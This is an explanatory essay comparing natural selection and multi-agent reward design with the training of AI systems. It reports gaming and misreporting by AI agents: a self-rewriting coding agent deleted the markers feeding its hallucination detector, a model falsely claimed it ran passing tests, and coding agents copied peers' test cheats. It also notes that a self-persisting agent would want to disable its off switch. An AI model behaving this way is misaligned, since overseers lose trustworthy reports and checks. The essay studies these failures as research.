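These agents had adopted someone else's standard as their own, but they had no way to question it. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward on only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops. Its internal reward rose while it reached the square less often, a decline that showed up only when measured by the absent caregiver's standard.

A caregiver could also teach the wrong goal by rewarding a step toward the intended one. If the caregiver gave the reward when the agent moved the boulder, and not when the second player reached the square, a simple learner would conclude that moving boulders is the goal.

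Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent is ready for independence when more feedback would no longer bring enough improvement to be worth getting. In their experiments, each doubling of the number of rewards cut the internal reward's squared error about tenfold, so the gains shrink quickly. But a learner can only roughly estimate the value of a more accurate internal reward, because it doesn't know what situations it will face. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that cultural evolution could provide this estimate instead, averaged over many learners.

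## What the comparison with natural evolution supports

Natural selection also averages over many learners. People on several sides of the debate cite it, some as a model for judging agents from outside and others as a warning about the agents such judging produces.

### How natural selection judges an organism

Squirrels have an urge to bury nuts in autumn because ancestors with that urge survived more winters. As Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a squirrel doesn't bury nuts in order to survive the winter. It may not even know that hoarding them means having food later.

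Natural selection doesn't require an organism to calculate its fitness. A squirrel acts on inherited urges and rewards, such as relief from hunger. The only evaluation is that some squirrels leave more descendants than others, so the next generation carries more of their genes.

Fitness is therefore a strictly outside check, because an organism can change its fitness by acting on the world but not by judging itself favorably. A squirrel that got the same satisfaction from burying pebbles as from burying food would still starve. Ring and Orseau's delusion box could show the squirrel whatever it wanted to see, but couldn't give it any more surviving descendants.

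Natural selection checks an animal's reward slowly, and the animal never receives the results as advice. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) points out that as a population evolves, each member faces new competitors, so a reward that used to match fitness may stop matching it. A standard can also be bad even if no one can game it. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs so that they can have more of their own (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*).

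### Rewards that come from the body

*Homeostatic* theories explain how inherited rewards might work. The body has a setpoint for each of several quantities, such as temperature, and an animal feels reward when it gets closer to one. In a simple version, D is the distance from the setpoint and the reward is

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal's setpoint is 37 degrees. If it warms up from 35 to 37 in the sun, it gets a reward of 2. If it stays in the sun and reaches 38, it gets a reward of −1. Whether the sunshine is pleasant depends on the animal's body temperature. The animal also can't gain reward overall by chilling itself to 35 and warming up again, because the −2 and the 2 cancel, as the terms do in potential-based shaping.

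Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, ask where the setpoints come from. They think the usual answer, evolution, only postpones the question, because evolution needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. Their own answer starts with two chemical processes, one that produces catalysts and another that builds a container around them. Each process would exhaust itself alone, but together they keep each other going and repair damage. The resulting unit can succeed or fail at persisting regardless of what anyone else wants from it.

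On this view, an AI that gets its reward from an engineer has no standard of success of its own, and adding a reward for curiosity just replaces one human-designed objective with another. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they haven't shown how the chemical account would apply to a brain. Even if it does, it gives designers little reason to build an agent that judges itself by whether it persists. Such an agent would have its own standard, but it would also have an obvious motive to disable its off switch.

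### Selection between groups

Selection can favour a trait that puts its owner at a disadvantage to its neighbours. The geneticist George Price found an equation that shows how. For a population divided into groups, *The Price Equation Program* gives it in this form:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Here p is the share of a group's members that have the trait, and w is the group's average number of offspring divided by the average for the whole population. The left side is the change in the trait's overall share. The first term on the right is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster. The second adds up the changes within groups, with more weight on groups that grow more.

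Suppose there are two groups of ten organisms, and each organism reproduces once and then dies. Cooperators help everyone in their group at some disadvantage to themselves, while defectors accept help but give none.

| | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators' share before | Cooperators' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8, leaving 3 offspring each | 2, leaving 3.5 each | 80% | 77% (24 of 31) |
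| Group B | 2, leaving 1 each | 8, leaving 1.5 each | 20% | 14% (2 of 14) |
| Both groups | 10 | 10 | 50% | 58% (26 of 45) |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group with most of the cooperators grows much faster. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

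Group A averages 3.1 offspring per member and group B 1.4, while the overall average is 2.25. So w is about 1.378 for A and 0.622 for B, and the two terms are:

Between groups: ½[(1.378 − 1)(0.8 − 0.5) + (0.622 − 1)(0.2 − 0.5)] ≈ +0.113

Within groups: ½[1.378 × (−0.026) + 0.622 × (−0.057)] ≈ −0.036

The total is about +0.078, which takes the cooperators from 50% to 58%.

This gain won't last by itself. If the groups never mix, group A will eventually make up nearly the whole population, and cooperators will keep losing share inside it. If the offspring mix and form new groups that all have the same share of cooperators, the first term is zero and only the loss remains. For the gain to last, new groups must keep forming in which cooperators are mostly with each other.

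*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* reports an experiment with engineered bacteria in which the cooperators sacrifice themselves. The cooperators persisted when the researchers split the population into groups so small that most contained only one type. By the paper's calculation, the cooperators' gain between groups equals their loss within groups at an average of about 1.5 cells per group.

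A positive first term doesn't prove that group living made the difference. Suppose tall plants leave three offspring and short plants leave one, whatever their neighbours are. Groups with more tall plants will grow faster, although being in a group has no effect on any plant. *Beyond formal equivalence* argues more generally that the algebra alone cannot reveal the level at which selection acts. Biologists can also describe many such cases as selection for helping relatives, and *Price's equation made clear* argues that both descriptions are of the same process.

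A designer who selects agents can choose whether to compare individuals or whole groups. A program that ranked the organisms within each group would pick the defectors in both groups, while one that ranked whole groups would pick the group with more cooperators.

### Whether an outer criterion becomes an agent's own

Evolution selected human brains for passing on genes, but people tend not to care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to illustrate the general danger that one optimiser can produce another with a different objective. Training might likewise select a network because it earns reward, and end up with one that plans towards something else. The paper calls the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof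 that this can happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more heavily on the comparison with evolution. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they argue that people who train AI resemble natural selection rather than engineers, because they keep whatever produces good behaviour without knowing what it is. Sweetness used to be a sign of nutritious food, so a taste for it spread, and now the tastiest foods are unhealthy. They expect an AI to acquire similar stand-ins for what its trainers wanted, and to pursue them in harmful ways once it has more options.

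One objection is that a lot of people do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* with a thought experiment. Suppose a safe treatment could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with something that prevented every illness and left the child's personality unchanged. They expect many parents would be delighted, which would mean those parents want healthy children, not copies of their genes. They also point out that sperm banks have to pay their donors.

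In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Quintin Pope argues that human evolution is very weak evidence about AI because it shaped people's values only indirectly. Evolution adjusted genes, which built a brain with certain rewards, and each person's values then formed through experience. Training, however, adjusts an AI's network directly, much as experience adjusts a brain. Pope also argues that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't value it, and selection couldn't favor those who valued it more.

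*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), also by Pope, points out that a brain updating twice per second would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Each person also learns their values afresh in the world they are born into, so people today didn't learn theirs in the Stone Age and carry them into a world of junk food. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two separate training runs than like one agent that left training and entered the real world.

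Pope is right about these differences, but human learning isn't a perfect match for AI training either:

| Process | What it changes directly | What sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Survival and reproduction |
| Selective breeding | Genes | The breeder |
| Learning within a lifetime | The brain | Mostly inherited rewards |
| Training a language model | The network's parameters | The developer |

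*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training resembles both learning and breeding in some ways. A dog breeder can choose the dogs' surroundings and stop breeding those that bite, and many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Unlike a dog's genome, a language model can also represent what its developers want. The post acknowledges that a model may understand what people want without caring about it.

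In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman instead compares training to evolution, and a lifetime of learning to what a trained model picks up from its prompt. Under certain assumptions, the expected change in an evolving trait follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest, and training changes a network in much the same way. But Pope's objection is mainly about what each process adjusts, and two processes can follow a gradient while adjusting very different things.

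Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the mechanisms differ, but *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that this makes matters worse. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. On their account, genes that made people care about honesty were a compact way to make them look honest. An AI model can store far more patterns, so training has less need of that shortcut. This is a plausible guess about human history, but if training can shape behavior in such detail, it might also let developers remove particular faults that a breeder could not.

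Human learning, like evolution, suggests that agents need not adopt the criterion that shaped them. Pope gives the example of a button that would give a person the greatest possible reward but kill someone in their family. Most people wouldn't press it, because they have come to value other things. But human learning suggests that an agent's values will be less strange than the comparison with evolution implies. Pope expects people's values to stay close to what they have found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them.

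Evolution's two levels match the search for rewards over a population better than they match ordinary training. In that search, a reward that differs from fitness can be what a limited learner needs. A designer can also bring reward and fitness closer together. In a simulation, a program can track every gene, so Abrantes and colleagues based their agents' reward on the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple environments, these agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. No animal could have had this reward, because animals can't sense how many copies of their genes exist.

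Some writers dispute that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that human intelligence was a huge success by evolution's own measure, since people multiplied instead of dying out. This population growth is evidence about results so far, not people's motives, and birth rates have fallen in every region of the world since 1950.

Pope also claims that we have no reason to mention evolution in forecasts of AI progress once we understand why human evolution went as it did and see that AI development lacks those causes. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection seems fair, since one case is enough to refute the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that want it. But it can't show how often selection fails to produce such agents or what they will want instead.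 Experiments on trained systems, such as the one where the agent went to the coin's old spot, are better evidence on both questions.

### A threshold instead of a maximum

Both sides of this dispute tend to describe evolution as optimising for fitness. Hamidi and Deacon think this description is incomplete, because an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce, however inefficiently it does so. They cite Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not generally optimise.

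Organisms can also avoid competition by finding a new way to live. Grass and grasshoppers both survive and reproduce, and it makes little sense to ask which is better. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that evolution doesn't rank all organisms on one scale. This violates completeness, the first of the five axioms behind the reward hypothesis, so evolution can't be represented as maximizing a single reward.

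But a threshold doesn't explain everything. In the example with two groups, every organism left at least one offspring, yet the share of cooperators changed. Organisms that live in the same way compete for the same food and space, and small differences in reproduction determine which traits spread. Hamidi and Deacon allow for this by describing adaptation as two processes working together, one that improves fitness within a way of life and one that produces new ways of life.

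Their other argument is about limits inside the body. An animal dies if it gets too hot, too dry or too hungry, so each need is more like a condition to meet than a quantity to maximise. Suppose a day of foraging carries a 2% risk of death, and an animal must keep its average risk at 1%. The best plan is to forage on half of all days. But as with the taxi's energy budget, no fixed penalty for risk would give the animal a reason to alternate.

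The mathematics is sound, but natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, and food and danger both affect that number. There is no separate limit on risk. A real animal can also forage when its reserves are low and hide when they are high, and a reward based on setpoints could teach it to do so. The argument works better as advice to designers, who may want an agent to stay within a limit on harm however much it could gain by exceeding it.

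Some evidence suggests that brains keep different rewards separate. Hamidi and Deacon cite a finding that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features instead of all sending the same signal. This counts somewhat against DeWeese's suggestion that brains use a common currency. They also cite simulations in which agents made up of several competing "selves" did better than agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments.

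### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Some AI systems now improve using both a threshold and a score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine", which changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the team tested each change on programming tasks.

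The system starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit whole files. In each round, it chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high benchmark scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code.

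After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The underlying language model never changed, but the agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best.

Keeping weaker agents helped. The best agent's lineage included two drops in score, and the system did worse when it kept only the latest working version. It also did worse when the original agent made all the changes, so the agents seem to have become better at improving themselves.

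The improvements also helped with a newer language model and on a different coding benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. This is good evidence that agents can choose their own improvements when something outside them measures the results.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself, because rewriting itself is a coding task. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on this assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a measure based on clades. In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure is closer to biological fitness, since an organism with many children but no grandchildren does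 not pass on its genes beyond one generation.

In the original system, the agents couldn't change how the archive worked or how it chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, in which agents can also modify their procedure for making changes. As agents gain control over more of the process, designers have to choose more carefully what the agents can't change.

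Zhang and colleagues saw what can go wrong when they used their system to fix a different fault. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, they had the agent's program add special markers to its records whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the tool use was faked. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such fakes.

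One agent scored 1.67 by making real improvements, such as deleting claims about tools it had not used. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

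The agent did not alter the detector or the score, but the detector relied on records that the agent's own code produced, so it wasn't an independent check. Selection by score alone would have favored the agent that cheated over the one that made real progress. The researchers could tell the two apart because they kept a record of every change and read it.

An organism can't cheat natural selection in this way. A cuckoo that leaves its eggs in another bird's nest deceives that bird, but it does have more surviving young. Nobody chose fitness as a measure of something else, so there is no gap between the measure and its purpose to exploit. A benchmark always has such a gap, because its designers want something that the score only partly captures. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring systems in which a part that the agent can't modify could evaluate and stop the rest. In their experiment,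 that part would have had to include the code that added the markers.

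## What happens when each agent is judged by a local measure

A score that covers only one agent's part of the work can lead to a bad result even if it is accurate and impossible to fake. Economists have studied this problem in fisheries since the 1950s.

### A fishery with too many boats

Suppose n boats fish the same bay and together catch n(10 − n) tonnes a day. They share the catch equally, so each boat gets 10 − n tonnes, and each new boat reduces every other boat's catch by a tonne a day.

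| Boats | Total catch | Each boat's catch | What the last boat adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | −7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

The owner of a sixth boat expects to catch 4 tonnes and joins, although the total catch falls below the 25 tonnes that five boats would take. Boats keep joining until nine of them share 9 tonnes, because a tenth would catch nothing. Each owner measures their own catch correctly, but that measure leaves out how much their boat reduces everyone else's catch.

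### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed a reward that includes this effect. They named it after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Researchers now usually call it the *difference reward*:

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

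G(z) is the group's result when the agents take the actions z, and G(z₋ᵢ) is the result with agent i's contribution removed. For the nth boat this is

n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n) = 11 − 2n

The fifth boat would earn 1 and the sixth −1, so only five boats enter. The formula equals the boat's own catch, 10 − n, minus the n − 1 tonnes that the other boats lose because of it. A daily licence fee of n − 1 tonnes per boat would therefore give real owners the same incentive.

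Wolpert and colleagues wanted each agent's reward to be *factored* and *learnable*. A reward is factored if a change in the agent's behaviour raises it exactly when that change improves the group's result. The difference reward is factored because the agent's actions don't affect the subtracted term. A reward is learnable if it depends strongly on the agent's own actions compared with everyone else's.

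The group's total is also a factored reward, but it is hard for an agent to learn from. Suppose each of 100 agents moves the total up or down by 1 at random. The other 99 together typically move it by about 10, so an agent can barely detect its own effect. Subtracting what the total would have been without the agent removes this noise.

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out that, in general, no reward can be perfect in both respects for every agent. In the fishery, for example, a reward that depended only on a boat's own choice would be very easy to learn from, but the boat couldn't learn from it to join four others and stay away from five.

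Requiring the agents' rewards to add up to the group's result doesn't prevent failure. The boats' catches already add up to the total, and the fishery still fails. The difference rewards of five boats add up to only 5, from a catch of 25, but this shortfall doesn't matter for software agents, whose rewards are only numbers used in training.

Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on 168 simulated agents. Each week, every agent picked one of seven nights to visit a bar, based on the rewards it had received for each night before. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest with six visitors. In a typical result after 2,000 weeks, the average weekly totals were:

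| What each agent received | Value of all seven nights |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The total for the whole week | 6.01 |
| The difference reward | 13.05 |

When agents were rewarded with equal shares, the total got worse over time. Agents rewarded with the whole week's total eventually found the best arrangement, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward.

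The best arrangement put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. An agent in the crowd receives a difference reward of almost zero, but moving to a night with six visitors would lower that night's value by about 0.03, so it has no reason to move. This is fine for software, but people might object to spending every visit in a packed bar to raise the group's total. The difference reward makes agents serve the group's objective, even if that objective leaves out something important.

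### The cost of asking what would have happened

To compute a difference reward, someone has to work out what the group would have achieved without the agent. In the bar problem this is easy, because the agent needs only the attendance on its own night. Wolpert and colleagues replace the agent's actions with zeros in the record and recalculate G, so they don't have to predict how everyone else would have reacted. This requires knowing the formula for G and which parts of the record the agent affected. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that researchers have estimated the missing term where they couldn't calculate it directly.

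Teams of language models often have no such formula, only a grade for the final answer. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that a shared grade doesn't show which agents contributed and can encourage agents to leave the work to others. One of its remedies compares the team's result with and without a given agent. This often helped on mathematics problems, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

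Removing an agent also changes what its teammates read, so *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assesses single messages instead. The method returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times with each one. An alternative earns credit if it leads to better results than the others. If the record contains everything that later agents read, the only error in the credit comes from the limited number of runs.

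Chen and colleagues tried this on a pair of models, one writing a plan and the other writing the solution. With four runs per alternative, the method's rankings correlated at 0.69 with a more careful ranking based on 16 runs. Two of these 16-run rankings correlated with each other at 0.73, so there was little room to improve. A network trained to predict the values without re-running anything reached only 0.29.

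The method uses a lot of computation, since comparing four alternatives takes 16 runs for one message. Its guarantee also no longer holds when the team has changed something outside the record, such as by emailing a customer, because restoring the conversation doesn't unsend the email.

### Selecting rewards by the group's result

Another approach is to let selection find a reward that makes agents consider each other. Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested this at DeepMind in two five-player video games where an apple is worth 1 point (*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, 2019).

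- In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns nothing, and the apples it produces go to whoever picks them.
- In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Like the boats, players who each pick as fast as they can destroy what they share.

Each player had a policy network that chose its actions, and most also had a small reward network. The reward network used the points all five players had recently earned to add a bonus or penalty to the player's own points. The policy network learned from the combined reward during play, while the reward network changed only through selection and mutation.

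Wang and colleagues compared several ways of selecting the reward networks. Without reward networks, the players' combined score settled at 0 in Cleanup, because nobody cleaned, and at about 400 in Harvest, which is what players get by picking as fast as possible. Giving each player its own reward network, selected by that player's score, didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. A network that made its owner clean would mostly have benefited the other four players, so it would have gained little advantage in selection.

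The researchers then gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's combined score, while still selecting policies by individual score. This worked about as well as a hand-designed reward for fairness from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Because everyone in a game has the same network, a network can't spread by leading its players to exploit others whose networks make them more generous.

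Individually selected reward networks also did very well when the program grouped cooperative players together, which increases the between-group term of the Price equation. This grouping did not help players without reward networks. The grouping also required a reliable measure of who was cooperative, whereas the shared networks worked with randomly grouped players.

The winning reward in Cleanup was fairly simple, and the researchers interpret it as rewarding a player for other players' points. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated one, perhaps because a player also had to notice when others were taking too much. A designer might not have predicted this difference.

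Individual learning can produce cooperation if selection for the group's result shapes what each individual finds rewarding. The experiment made this easier by giving every player perfect knowledge of the others' scores. Someone also had to define the group and add up its score, which is simple for five players collecting apples but much harder for companies whose agents share the internet.

### When people copy the most successful assistant

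People today probably choose the AI assistant that does best for them, and nobody selects assistants by the combined result for everyone they affect. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated where this could lead.

Three language models wrote strategies for simple games, under instructions to favour either the group or themselves. Each of 512 simulated users had an assistant that played one of these strategies. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy the model and instruction of others who had earned more.

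In one game, each player could keep 1 point or contribute it. The game doubled all contributions and divided them equally among the n players. Contributing raised the group's total by 1 point but left the contributor worse off by 1 − 2/n points, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. The other games involved preventing a disaster and harvesting a shared resource. The table shows the final results on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

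| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Small groups probably did better because some of them, by chance, were made up entirely of cooperative assistants. If half of all assistants are cooperative, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four, and the users in those groups earn enough for others to copy them. It almost never happens in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues say their results indicate risks rather than predict what real users will do, since the assistants in these games couldn't talk to each other or build a reputation.

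Agents that can talk to each other may still deplete a shared resource. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language models share resources such as a fishery, only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. A better reward wouldn't necessarily improve that reasoning.

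Rules can help agents that understand the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents propose and vote on fishery rules, which the program then enforced. When fish were plentiful, this raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there weren't enough fish to keep all five alive.

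### How accepted shortcuts spread

Agents that work together can also learn from each other what counts as success. In Vaid's experiments on coding teams, a program accepted any submission that passed the visible tests. But one test for each problem expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution always failed. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report tasks they couldn't complete, so an agent that followed them never had its work accepted.

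Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Both figures come from a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. The teams produced the record as they worked, so the agents that saw cheating may also have had problems that made cheating more tempting.

A more controlled experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in a prepared record:

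| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, but gpt-5.6-luna often cheated here without an example. One reason is that the instructions stated that passing the visible tests meant acceptance. With that sentence alone, 30 of 68 agents working by themselves cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

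Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method. To test the effect of permission, Vaid kept the cheat the same and added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. The agents that still copied the cheat may have done so because it worked and no honest solution could pass.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller average effect. They put three agents in a team with a scripted fourth member, whose behaviour they assigned at random. On impossible coding tasks, 62.9% of agents cheated when the fourth member said nothing, 66.2% when it said it had cheated and that "everyone does it", and 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem honestly.

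The models behind these averages differed widely. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and submitted its work without reading the message. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78.3% of cases with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one. Some agents also adopted the excuse. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was following "the team's established practice", although the only evidence was one message.

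The smaller average doesn't contradict Vaid's results, because Ozer and colleagues' agents read a short message about cheating on a different task, while Vaid's could read code that had passed the tests for their own task. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheating passes between coding agents, but in their tests Claude Opus 4.7 copied it far more often than GPT-5.5. A model that resists cheating in one setting may therefore not resist it in another.

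A difference reward wouldn't have stopped the cheating in Vaid's teams. If the team's result is the number of accepted programs, an agent that cheats adds one to it and earns full credit. The acceptance rule has to change, and Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Honest teammates can also help if they speak up early enough. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat before it was accepted or rejected, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the program had accepted the cheat, 82% did.
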